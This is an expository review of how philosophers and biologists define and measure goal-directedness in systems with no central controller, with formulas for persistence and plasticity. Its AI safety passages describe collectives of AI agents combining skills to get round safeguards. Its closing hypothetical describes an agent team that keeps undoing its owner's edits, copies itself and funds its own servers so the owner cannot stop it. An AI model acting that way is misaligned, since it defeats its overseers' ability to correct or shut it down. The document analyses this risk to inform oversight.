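# Detecting goal-directed agency in distributed systems with no central controller

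## The question and the concepts it needs

Some systems made of many parts repeatedly return to the same state, although no part controls the rest. Examples include regenerating tissue, ant colonies, some markets and possibly groups of AI agents. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed different definitions of what it means for such a system to pursue a goal, and different tests for whether it does.

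Three cases show how wide the range is. When a biologist cuts a piece out of the middle of a planarian flatworm, the cells of the piece normally rebuild a whole worm with one head, and then stop. The other two cases are imaginary but plausible. In the second, several AI agents work on one code base. One is instructed to fix bugs, another to update the documentation, and another to make the tests run faster. No instruction mentions a certain old module, yet each time one agent deletes it, the others' edits restore it within a day. In the third, a large forced sale in a commodity market lowers the price by a fifth. Over the following week the price climbs back to about its earlier level, though no trader was aiming for it.

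Whether anything in these cases has a goal is really three questions. The first is whether the system pursues a goal or merely ends up somewhere. The second is whose goal it is. The agents may restore the module because of a line in a prompt they all share, and a price may hold steady because a cartel defends it. In such cases the goal belongs to whatever steers the collective. The third, a practical one, is whether the answer should change what an overseer does. The module is a nuisance to its owner either way, but if one agent's instructions cause the trouble, the owner can rewrite them. If the trouble comes from how the agents respond to one another, rewriting any single agent may not help.

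### Terms

A *distributed system* here means a system whose parts act on local information, with no part that holds the overall goal or commands the rest. Engineers use the term more loosely for any set of networked computers, including sets that one machine coordinates. *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to reach a certain state from varied starting points and despite disturbance. This definition does not require a mind or a living thing. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, uses the word in a similar engineering sense, for a feedback system that works to bring about a specific state of affairs.

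A *set point* is the target state towards which a system corrects itself, such as 20 degrees for a room thermostat. A thermostat's dial holds its set point, but no single cell could do this for a tissue because, as Levin points out, the length of a limb and the layout of a face are not defined at the scale of a cell. If growing tissue corrects itself towards such targets, its cells hold the set point jointly. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) locate the flatworm's target number of heads in a stable electrical pattern across the tissue, which experimenters can rewrite.

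*Agency* is goal-directedness whose source lies in the system itself, and authors differ on what more it requires. *Coping and Co-creation* adopts a much more demanding definition, under which an agent is an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. A flatworm meets this definition, but a thermostat does not. A group of software agents that depends on its owner for electricity very probably would not meet it either, however persistently it restored the module.

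### Feedback and coordinated parts

The modern discussion grew out of wartime engineering. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one. Engineers had long used that principle in steam-engine governors and thermostats. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth extended it to animals and people.

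*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism qualifies. A clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition. Nor does a gun, because somebody may use it for a purpose but can equally well fire it at random.

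Unlike the gun, the torpedo has *negative feedback*, which means that the margin of error between its present state and its goal controls its behaviour. The torpedo picks up the sound of the ship, the angle of the sound gives the error in its course, the error turns the rudder, and the turn reduces the error. (Positive feedback instead adds to the input signal.) A system can have feedback from a goal and still never reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots its moving target, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further, and swings ever more widely until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

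Later writers have sometimes made the 1943 position stricter than it was. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, report it as the claim that negative feedback must govern all goal-directed behaviour. The original wording is that purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require" negative feedback. The 1943 paper also allows for purposeful acts that are not corrected once they have begun, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any signal from the prey to alter.

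In the 1950s, the philosophers Sommerhoff and Braithwaite identified goal-directed systems by their behaviour rather than their mechanism. According to Lee and McShea, Sommerhoff required such a system to be flexible, modifying what it did with respect to its target. Braithwaite required it to move towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Almost every later test relies on two properties that come from this work. *Persistence* is the tendency to move towards the goal more often than expected by chance, including after a disturbance. For example, a torpedo that veers towards a passing pod of whales turns back to the ship once they have gone. *Plasticity* is the ability to find an efficient route to the goal from different starting points, such as south or west of the ship.

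Both properties also appear in systems that hardly anyone would describe as having goals. A ball placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back if pushed aside. Its movements are as persistent and plastic as the torpedo's, so a definition based only on movements counts the ball as goal-directed. Philosophers call this the problem of *overbreadth*.

Ernest Nagel, who gave his account its best-known form in lectures of 1977, tried to solve this problem by examining a system's internal parts. He argued that in a goal-directed system, a deviation changes some parts, and other parts respond to that change in a way that corrects the deviation. His standard example was the human body, which holds the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. The torpedo meets this condition because its microphone, steering gear and rudder respond to one another. If an engineer disconnected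 the microphone, the torpedo could still move but would go past the ship. The ball does not meet the condition because it has no correcting part that could be disconnected.

Nagel's account suits distributed systems better than his examples suggest. It requires parts that compensate for one another's changes, but none of them has to be in charge, so flatworm tissue could satisfy it without a master cell. The market is harder to classify. Buyers and sellers respond to one another, and when the price falls, some of them buy, which pushes it up again. One could describe this as correction by coordinated parts, or one could say that costs and demand determine where the price settles, as the shape of a bowl determines where a ball comes to rest.

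Nagel knew that the boundary between goal-directed systems and others was not clean. He added a condition called "orthogonality" to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds it somewhat obscure. Okasha also observes that participants in this debate mostly assumed that goal-directedness is an objective property and that they could recognise it when they saw it. Nagel had some doubts about this. In a passage that Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalls that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he leaves open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis.

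It is also hard to identify a system's goal when the system fails to reach it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler in which a cat crouches before a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat's behavior is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird. The obvious solution is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse or a bird had appeared. Tugby argues that philosophers have not managed to build a watertight definition from this idea. It works better as a research method, because an experimenter can release a mouse and observe what the cat does.

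### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies an observer can use to predict what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. The *design stance* ignores the physical makeup and assumes the thing will behave as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. People who play chess against a computer do this without noticing when they expect it to leave a knight alone because taking it would lose a rook.

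Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably yields many predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and nothing more is needed. He considers the objection that this would give everything beliefs and desires, using the lectern in his lecture hall as the example. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. He rejects the case because the audience already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose beliefs for it that fit, so the story gives them no new prediction. The same reply works against the ball, because a little mechanics already predicts its every movement.

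Dennett argues that goals exist even for observers who can predict everything from physics. He imagines Martians who can compute every particle on Wall Street and so foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they do not also see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well the stance predicts is an objective fact.

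The argument concerns brokers and does not automatically extend to the market. The market counts as an agent only if an observer who treats it as one agent seeking a certain price can predict something that they could not by treating it as many separate traders. Even successful predictions do not always show what the goal is. The thermostat's inner states would work just as well for controlling the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so they are hardly about heat. Dennett argues that these alternative interpretations disappear only as a device gains more senses and more ways to act.

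### Basal cognition

*Basal cognition* is the study of sensing, memory, learning and goal pursuit in cells, tissues and organisms without nervous systems. Its premise, stated in *Reframing cognition* (Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues, 2021), is that cognitive science should treat its subject as other life sciences treat theirs, and expect simple organisms to shed light on complex ones. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) defines cognition as the means by which an organism senses and processes information so that it can become familiar with its surroundings, judge their value to it and deal with them. On this definition, cognition serves the organism's "existential goals", above all staying alive, growing or thriving, and reproducing. Lyon finds eight cognitive capacities in well-studied bacteria: sensing, valence (marking a situation as good or bad for the organism), behaviour, memory, learning,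 anticipation, combining signals into a decision, and communication.

This definition is of limited use for the three opening cases, for two reasons. It includes goals in the meaning of cognition, so arguing that tissue has goals because it is cognitive would be circular. A later version by Lyon, which Chis-Ciure and Levin quote, replaces "existential goals" with "existential needs". The definition also covers only organisms, which leaves out markets and software. The laboratory practice may still carry over, because researchers who cannot interview their subjects have had to devise other ways of finding out what those subjects are doing.

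*On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) reports that some critics of the field deny that "learning" or "memory" in a cell much resembles what psychologists study under those names. Other critics hold that cognition requires mental representations of a kind that bacteria lack. Even if both objections are right, a flatworm fragment could still be goal-directed in the sense defined above, which requires neither memory nor representation.

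### The concern in AI safety

Developers usually test and train AI systems one at a time. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start from the possibility that several simpler agents might inadvertently form a collective agent, with capabilities and goals that none of the members has. They think this requires no leader or even a common objective, and mention improvising jazz musicians, a school of fish avoiding a predator, and a market of buyers and sellers. The dangers they cite include agents that each act rationally but together exhaust a shared resource, and agents that combine individually harmless skills to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. An overseer who inspected each agent separately might miss such dangers. A system's organisation can also direct it towards an outcome that its designer never meant, a point that Tugby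 traces back to Rosenblueth and Wiener.

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether such collectives exist and how to recognise one. Conceptual argument can settle what would count as a goal, but not whether a given system has one. Observed trajectories show how directly and reliably a system reaches a state, but the ball in the bowl would score well on many measures of this. *Perturbation tests* go further because the experimenter blocks, displaces or rewrites something and records whether and how the system compensates. Formal models give exact conditions under which a goal-based description predicts better than its rivals, or one agent can stand in for many. In experiments on artificial groups, the researchers wrote the rules, so they can check that no member contains the goal of the whole. Evidence about markets and deployed AI systems comes largely from observation, with real consequences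 at stake and few chances to repeat a shock.

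## What biologists and philosophers count as a goal-directed system

Persistence and plasticity do not distinguish a torpedo from a ball in a bowl, so recent accounts of goal-directedness add conditions or start from a different idea. They disagree about which systems qualify. The biologist Michael Levin counts anything that corrects itself towards a target, and grades these systems by how capably they do so. Pierrick Bourrat and Andrew Barron consider only entities that can keep themselves alive and reproduce. Organisational accounts require a system to produce its own standards of success. Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea look for the source of direction outside the thing that moves.

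Part of the disagreement is about the word "agent". Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, summarises Okasha's range of meanings, which runs from anything whose actions have an internal source to only those things whose actions express a prior mental intention. The meanings in between involve norms, or standards by which an action can succeed or fail. None of the four accounts below requires a prior intention.

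### Levin's scale of goal pursuit

In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) adopt William James's definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. A newt's cells, for example, can build a kidney tubule by signalling to one another or by bending a cell's internal skeleton. If a system still reaches its usual goal after an experimenter blocks its usual route, no single fixed routine can explain the result.

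On this view, an agent is any system that can promote its goals, whether or not it is conscious or alive. A group is an agent to the extent that its parts work together well enough to achieve goals that differ in scale or kind from the parts' own. Levin and Resnik think the approach could apply to ant colonies, bird flocks, economies and artificially intelligent machines.

Levin calls the reach of an agent its *cognitive light cone*, the region of space and time in which a departure from the target can prompt the system to act. (In physics, a light cone marks the events that a signal from a given point can reach.) A cell that corrects only its own acidity has a smaller cone than salamander tissue that regrows exactly as much of a limb as the animal lost. Chis-Ciure and Levin define the cone by the largest-scale goal that a system reliably achieves despite external obstacles and disturbances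 to its own parts. Levin and Resnik define it by the goals a system can pursue, including goals it never reaches, as when an embryo starts to develop but later miscarries. Experimenters can measure what a system achieves more easily than what it only pursues.

Levin and Resnik also list 26 characteristics that place a system on the scale, from persistence and plasticity through learning, planning and language to morality. Some are closely related. An animal that can cool itself by sweating, panting or sitting in the shade shows *diversity*, because it has several ways to reach one goal. A bird trapped in an airport that builds its nest on a steel beam shows *novelty*, because it has never built that way before. Levin and Resnik compare goal-directedness to a family resemblance, in which members share overlapping features, so the list is not a definition. They require only that a system have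 both persistence and plasticity, a minimum that a thermostat meets and a chunk of granite does not.

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, arranges systems on a scale by what it takes to change their behaviour. Changing how a mechanical clock behaves means rebuilding it, which requires a good deal of knowledge about its workings. For a thermostat, changing the set point is enough. A trainer can change a dog's behaviour with rewards without knowing how its brain stores the lesson, and an argument may be enough to change a person's. Placing a system too high on this scale means attributing mental states to it that don't improve predictions, such as hopes to a thermostat. Placing it too low means adjusting by hand many details that the system would have managed itself.

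The ball in the bowl seems to meet the minimum on the list, but Levin and Resnik also hold that a goal exists only where the tools of goal-based science, such as control theory, give good prediction and control. The ball fails that standard, as it fails Dennett's. They also insist that only experiments that disturb a system can reveal its competence, but pushing the ball does not distinguish it from a goal-directed system. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, proposes a measure that separates the cases better. Watson asks how well a whole resolves conflicts among its parts, which requires it to pass up short-term gains. A ball does not pass up such gains, since it never rolls uphill to reach a deeper hollow on the other side.

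### The relocation test

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, ask whether a system is even a candidate for having a goal. They set aside the question of whether it truly has one, which they think leads to endless disputes about representation. Their test is to imagine isolating the entity and placing it at random in its biologically normal environment, then to consider whether it could maintain itself and reproduce for some time. The normal environment consists of the things with which the entity routinely exchanges material, energy or information.

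The reasoning is about ownership. If an entity survives only in one exact position within something larger, it is a component, and any goal belongs to the larger thing. Bourrat and Barron regard crediting the component with the goal as a fallacy. Their verdicts run up the levels of biological organisation:

| Entity | What happens after a random move | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | It lacks a site where copying can start, so the cell does not copy it, and outside the nucleus the cell may destroy it | No |
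| Chromosome | The cell can still copy it elsewhere in the nucleus, but not outside | Only within the nucleus |
| Cell | Free-living cells do well; many body cells survive for a time and some divide, but long motor neurons soon die | Yes, in many cases |
| Tissue | A skin graft dies unless it connects to a sufficient blood supply | Usually not |
| Organ | It fails unless a surgeon reconnects it to the body's other systems | Usually not |
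| Organism | It lives and reproduces for a time | Yes, in most cases |
| Insect colony | Beekeepers routinely move whole hives, which go on growing and reproducing | Yes, in many cases |

The bee colony passes the test as a whole although no bee directs it, so the test does not favour systems with a central controller.

The answers depend on the environment chosen. Retrotransposons, for example, are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. Some carry the code for the enzymes they need and pass the test anywhere in the cell, while others pass only if neighbouring elements supply those enzymes. Bourrat and Barron accept that the choice of environment is somewhat arbitrary and that no general solution exists.

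They also consider an objection from organoids, which are miniature organ-like structures grown from stem cells. Organoids live outside any body, which seems to contradict the verdict on organs. Bourrat and Barron reply that an organoid's relevant environment is the whole laboratory, and that an organoid put down at random there would die. The reply works, but only because they drew the boundary at the laboratory walls. If they had drawn it at the edge of the culture dish, the organoid might have passed.

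Self-repairing tissue is a difficult case for this test. A tissue may correct its shape towards a target while depending entirely on the body's blood supply, and under the test only the organism then counts as goal-directed. The flatworm fragment is not ruled out in this way, because it can live on its own and becomes a whole worm. The test is also of little help in identifying which goal a candidate pursues. Bourrat and Barron consider only survival and reproduction, and leave out more immediate goals, such as a cheetah's goal of catching its prey.

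Bourrat and Barron separate the question of whether a system has a goal from the question of whether it is useful to explain the system by one. A heart fails the relocation test, yet "the heart is for pumping blood" can replace a book on fluid flow, muscle and nerve for a reader who needs only the function. Similarly, they would let an economist say that a market "seeks" a price, if that helped, without accepting that the market is even a candidate for having goals. Explaining things by goals can also suggest hypotheses to test, but it can mislead. Biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which kept them from seeing that the workers collectively control her. For Dennett, by contrast, having a goal just means that the system's behavior can be reliably predicted by assuming it has one.

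### Organisational accounts

On organisational accounts, such as the one Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009, a system must produce its own individuality and its own norms, mainly because a goal must be something the system can fail to reach. A system could never fail if its goal were simply an *attractor*, a state towards which it tends to move from a range of starting points. Barandiaran and Rama consider this simpler definition in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. Under it, wherever a system ended up would count as its goal, and the primary goal of every living thing would be to die.

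Some biologists and philosophers derive the standard for whether a part is working properly from self-maintenance. A living body constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it going, and each part relies on the others. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and veins need it to do so to maintain themselves and the whole body. That need also determines how fast the heart should beat, so a heart that beats too slowly is failing by a standard that comes from the body itself and doesn't depend on a designer or observer.

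Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from bodies to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because repeatedly acting on it strengthens the nerve and muscle connections behind it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, they write, but a web of interdependent habits can have conditions for its own survival, and therefore norms. Particular goals, such as getting a drink, belong to this web as means to wider goals.

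From this they derive three minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system must begin the behaviour in relation to a goal. While acting, it must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy. Finally, it must stop in a way that makes sense given the goal, which means moving on after success and, after failure, trying again, trying something else or giving up. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale, finds none in the fridge, the pantry or a nearby shop, gets some from a café and then starts looking for the right glass. The ball in the bowl fails the third requirement, because reaching the bottom doesn't change what it does next.

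These requirements are useful even to someone who rejects the theory of norms behind them, because an observer can check how a system stops. The theory does not easily explain behaviour that destroys the system performing it. In *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they die soon afterwards, while males that experimenters keep apart from females live longer. The mating males are plainly pursuing something, but their success cannot be judged by whether they maintain their bodies, so a defender of the theory would have to appeal to the maintenance of their web of behaviour or of their lineage.

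### Fields outside and control inside

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, accept persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness and argue that a *field* produces them. A field is a larger physical structure that surrounds an entity and guides it wherever it is. For example, a dung beetle must get its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles steal it. The beetle keeps a straight course over stones and through grass using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view upwards, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

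The beetle needs its eyes, brain and legs, but they hold no fresh information about which way leads out. Babcock and McShea argue that a route stored inside the beetle would be fragile, because one knock could send the beetle off course permanently, whereas light from the sky can correct its course wherever it is. Similarly, they argue that a cell in an embryo has no information about the needs of the whole body, so chemical gradients much larger than the cell must guide it to its place.

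Goal-directedness usually comes from outside the directed thing, while agency depends on how much of the guidance comes from inside it. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out. The other swims out to escape noisy children, guided by brain states that correspond to wanting peace and quiet. Both are goal-directed, but only the second leaves the shore as an agent. Agency generally increases with the number and depth of the guiding structures inside a system.

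This theory uses control to distinguish clearly between goal-directedness and agency. Babcock and McShea follow Dennett in saying that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. Someone who throws dice may determine how they land without controlling the result.

The flatworm shows why the distinction helps with distributed systems, where a structure can be outside each part but inside the whole. The electrical pattern that stores the worm's number of heads is larger than any one cell, so it guides each cell from outside. But the pattern lies inside the worm, so its guidance counts towards the worm's agency.

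Babcock and McShea accept some consequences that others would treat as refutations. On their account, a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it. A hurricane has a little agency, because its rotating winds direct the eye and the eye wall within it. A bacterium that wanders where there is no food gradient has more agency than one that follows a gradient to food, even though the wanderer will starve. Babcock and McShea expect defenders of organisational accounts to deny that the wanderer is acting as an agent, since its movements do nothing to maintain it. They reply that more agency is not always better for an organism, and that living things benefit from giving some of it up to their surroundings.

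Levin and Resnik find fields helpful but insufficient, because cells interpret the signals they receive in light of their past. Whether a system counts as goal-directed also depends on what lies inside it, which Babcock and McShea admit can be hard to settle. For example, if an ant colony is a kind of organism, an individual ant may be mainly a part of the colony's agency.

### Whether agency explains anything

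All four accounts assume that the concept of a goal, or of agency, is useful in biology. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reject this assumption for agency in *Biological agency*, concluding that agency is a concept without a research programme. They argue against the idea that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed self-determination that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They accept that organisms behave as if they had goals. In organisms without complex nervous systems, they say, this behaviour is simply an adaptation, which arose because selection favoured ancestors that sought food or fought infection.

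DiFrisco and Gawne argue that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. If a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, an observer could say that dying was its goal. To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher must link the goal to something detectable other than the outcome, and they doubt that this is possible without appeal to selection. Humans are an exception because they can report what they want. DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that attributing agency to a system yields no predictions. Saying that a body pursues the goal of healing its wounds does not help a researcher predict when healing will fail, but a model of the signals that pass between cells might.

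Some argue that nobody can test whether a whole system, as opposed to its parts, causes something, because an experimenter cannot disturb the whole without disturbing the parts. They apply this argument to groups such as flocks. In their view, a bird flies differently in a flock than alone because of how the birds respond to one another, and calling the flock an agent is at best an optional way of describing the same facts.

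Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation of behaviour. Ball sees agency as a phenomenon that itself needs a mechanistic explanation, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice. Natural selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but it does not predict when a hare will turn, whether a tired fox will give up or how either animal weighs hunger against danger. Researchers developing a theory of agency would look for what such decisions have in common across species. Ball concedes that some advocates overreach, and agrees that a whole can affect its parts without any mysterious cause.

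Ball's reply answers the charge that agency must compete with mechanisms, but it leaves open how to tell when a system has agency. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda says any naturalistic account of agency should locate it among the causes of things and show that explanations cannot do without it. Few would say that any account has yet done both. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports that no proper theory of agency exists. In the article, Henry Potter, who works on agency with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, says the main way forward is to develop measurable indicators of the different dimensions of agency. Okasha told the magazine that agency often seems to be just "a fancy synonym" for flexible behaviour.

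The demand for something detectable other than the outcome is fair, and researchers may have met it in flatworms. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that a flatworm's electrical pattern can store a different number of heads from the number the worm has now. A researcher can therefore read the target number before an injured worm reaches it.

The same pattern is central to a dispute about cognition. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin's summary, the philosopher Fred Adams argued in 2018 that researchers who find "learning" and "decisions" in cells are using those words too loosely. Adams holds that real cognition needs representations that are about something, present it in a particular way and can be wrong. (As an example of presentation, somebody may believe that the morning star is bright without believing it of the evening star, although both are Venus.) Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that the flatworm's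 pattern is about a future body, that cells interpret it as an arbitrary sign, and that tissue can misread such patterns and build the wrong structure. Their answer is reasonable on aboutness and error but weaker on presentation, since an arbitrary sign need not present its object in one way rather than another.

Carrie Figdor objected in 2022 that cognitive functions evolve together with the physical structures that carry them out, so we ignore the histories that make each process what it is when we give processes in distant lineages the same name because they play similar roles. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that calling a tissue cognitive means claiming that certain tools, such as training, will work on it, and that experiments must decide whether they do. Their reply defends only a method. Figdor could accept that the same training procedure works on worms and people and still deny that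 they share a cognitive function.

### A team of AI agents on rented servers

None of these authors analyzes a team of AI agents, so the verdicts below extend their criteria to that case. Suppose the team's owner rents servers by the month to run the agents whose edits keep restoring an old module.

On Levin's account, whether the team is goal-directed has to be tested by experiment. The owner could withdraw one agent's permission to edit the module and see whether the others still restore it or rebuild the same functions under another name. If they do, the team reaches the same end by different means. The size of its light cone would depend on how large a change it corrects and how long afterwards. It might restore a single file within a day, or the structure of the whole product over several months. The goal would belong to the team only if it differed from what any member was doing alone.

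The result of the relocation test depends on what counts as the team's normal environment. If that includes a paid account and access to the underlying AI models, the owner can move the team to another server and it will carry on, rather like a retrotransposon that uses enzymes supplied by its neighbours. It might also reproduce, if its agents can start copies of themselves. If the environment doesn't include the account, the team stops when the rent runs out. The test could therefore rule out a team that pursues tasks persistently but cannot maintain itself. Bourrat and Barron designed the test for biology, and an overseer who relied on it could overlook a team that does damage long before the rent is due. A team that earned money and paid for its own servers would come much closer to passing in an environment without a paid account, and its owner could no longer stop it by not paying.

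Organisational accounts would very probably exclude the team, because the owner supplies both the electricity and the standard of success. That could change if the agents began to restore their own accounts, prompts and running processes, and came to depend on one another's repairs. Barandiaran and Rama's requirements for behaviour are easier to check, because an overseer can see in the logs whether the agents change strategy when something blocks them and whether they turn to other work once the module is back.

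For Babcock and McShea, the main question would be where the guidance comes from. A prompt is a field only by analogy, because it is not a physical structure surrounding the agents, but Babcock and McShea's definition of control still applies. If the owner rewrites the shared instructions and the team stops restoring the module, the instructions controlled that behaviour. In that case the team was goal-directed, but its goal came from the owner. If the agents wrote the controlling instruction themselves, for example in a shared task list, the guidance came from inside the team, provided the list counts as part of the team. If the agents keep restoring the module no matter how anyone changes the instructions, the guidance may come from how the agents respond to one another. It may also come from the code base, where the same failing test could lead each agent in turn to restore the module.

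## Measuring goal pursuit from observed behaviour

Most accounts of goal-directedness require at least persistence and plasticity, and some researchers have tried to measure how much of each a system has. The only data these measures need from the system is a record of what it did, such as the track of a swimming bacterium or the log of a coding team's edits. The observer compares this record with a baseline, usually a *null model* such as a random walk, which describes how a system with no goal would behave.

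### Persistence and plasticity as numbers

Lee and McShea measure persistence by counting moves. The observer first decides what the goal is, then divides the record into moves and counts a move as good if it brings the system closer to that goal. G is the number of good moves, N is the number of all moves, and R is the proportion of good moves that a system moving at random in the same surroundings would make. Persistence is then

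P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

A system has a persistence of 1 if all its moves lead towards the goal and 0 if it does no better than chance. On an open line, half of all random moves lead towards the goal, so R, the share expected by chance, is 0.5. A system that makes 60 of its 100 moves towards the goal then has a persistence of 0.2. Persistence usually means returning to course after a disturbance, but the formula does not include how the system reached its position. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance puts the system at a new point, so it is enough to measure how strongly the system tends towards the goal from any point.

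The chance rate R depends on the surroundings. Lee and McShea illustrate this with a square grid on which things can move only to a neighbouring point. Something in the open, on the same row as the goal, has four possible moves, only one of which brings it closer, so R is 0.25. In a corner, every available move leads closer to the goal, so R is 1 and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. This makes sense, since nobody can tell whether a thing is pursuing a goal when it has nowhere else to go. R also has to include other influences on movement, such as a magnetic field's pull on a bacterium when the observer is interested only in its search for food.

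Plasticity measures how directly the system reaches its goal. The observer records many trips from different starting distances, plots the length of each path against the starting distance and fits a straight line. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of that line. A system that always takes the shortest path travels one extra metre for each extra metre of starting distance, so its slope and plasticity are both 1. If each extra metre of distance adds four metres of travel, plasticity is 0.25. The standard here is perfect pursuit rather than a random walk, because a random walker on a line or a flat surface eventually reaches any point, but the lengths of its trips vary enormously. Lee and McShea fit the line to medians so that a few very long trips do not distort it.

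A system can score high on persistence and low on plasticity, or the reverse. Lee and McShea imagine a person who always has the goal in mind but approaches it in endless fine zigzags, each ending only slightly closer to the goal. This person is very persistent but not very plastic. Another person mostly moves in tiny random steps but occasionally strides straight towards the goal, and so has low persistence and high plasticity.

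### A bacterium and a fingertip

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to tracks of the bacterium *E. coli*, which another laboratory had recorded in a narrow channel. The concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily from one end to the other. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction, and its runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea divided the channel into bands and checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up the gradient. In one typical band, 14,329 of 27,560 moves were up the gradient, or 52 per cent against a chance rate of 50 per cent, so persistence was 0.04. Persistence was about the same in most of the other bands. Such a slight bias is detectable only because there were so many moves, since 52 out of 100 could easily be due to chance.

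Plasticity was calculated from the paths of bacteria that reached an imaginary goal line across the channel. The slope was 1.40 for one line, giving a plasticity of 0.714, and 1.99 for a second line nearer the attractant, giving a plasticity of 0.502.

These plasticity scores are hard to reconcile with a persistence of 0.04. If a bacterium took steps of equal length and 52 per cent of them led up the gradient, it would gain four steps in every hundred. On average it would travel 25 times its starting distance from the line before reaching it, so its plasticity would also be about 0.04. Real steps vary in length, and the median trip is shorter than the average one, but the gap is probably mainly due to how the tracks were selected. Lee and McShea could use only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, and these had mostly swum fairly straight. They acknowledge the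 selection but see no reason why it should bias the slope. The persistence score is the safer description of the bacteria because it also includes those that never reached a line.

In the second demonstration, a person had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. The finger started at the centre of a 17 by 9 grid and moved along the grid lines in steps of about 2.5 centimetres. Lee and McShea ran the search 40 times with the source in different places. On average, the person first felt the heat from 3.9 steps away. Between three and four steps from the source, 85 of 120 moves were good, against a chance rate of 44 per cent, so persistence was 0.48. Over distances of up to 12 steps, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 by Lee and McShea's rounding. Plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra unit of distance added 5.7 steps to the path. The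 set-up partly explains the low value, because the person had to search most of the plate without any signal, and even a perfect searcher could not cut diagonally across the grid.

Between 5 and 12 steps from the source, where the person usually could not feel heat, persistence was still between 0.09 and 0.26. Lee and McShea suggest that the person could see the edges of the plate and steered away from them to cover new ground, which the chance rate did not account for. So a searcher with almost no information about the goal's location scored at least twice as high as bacteria following a gradient. An error in the chance rate can easily be larger than a real effect. Small samples can be just as misleading. At the greatest distance, the record contained only two moves, and both were good, so persistence was a perfect 1.

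The person scored higher than the bacteria on persistence and lower on plasticity, but Lee and McShea refuse to rank the two because a score describes a system in particular surroundings. A person immersed in the bacteria's channel would be concerned with drowning, not food. They recommend comparing systems in similar settings, such as two related species of migrating bird or two generations of a floor-sweeping robot. Yet they use the opposite patterns of scores as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. That inference relies on the comparison they reject, so their example of two imaginary people supports it better than the data do.

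### Search efficiency

Many biological problems do not involve movement through space. A cell exposed to a poison, for example, has to change the activity of the right genes. Lee and McShea think their measures could apply to such cases, with the system's state in place of its position. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a different measure for these cases, based on the idea of a *problem space*, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1970s to describe how people and computers solve problems.

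Chis-Ciure and Levin define a problem space by five things:

- the states the system can be in, some of which are goals
- the operations that change one state into another, each with a cost
- the constraints, which exclude impossible moves
- an evaluation, which grades states as better or worse for the system
- a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the system in effect looks

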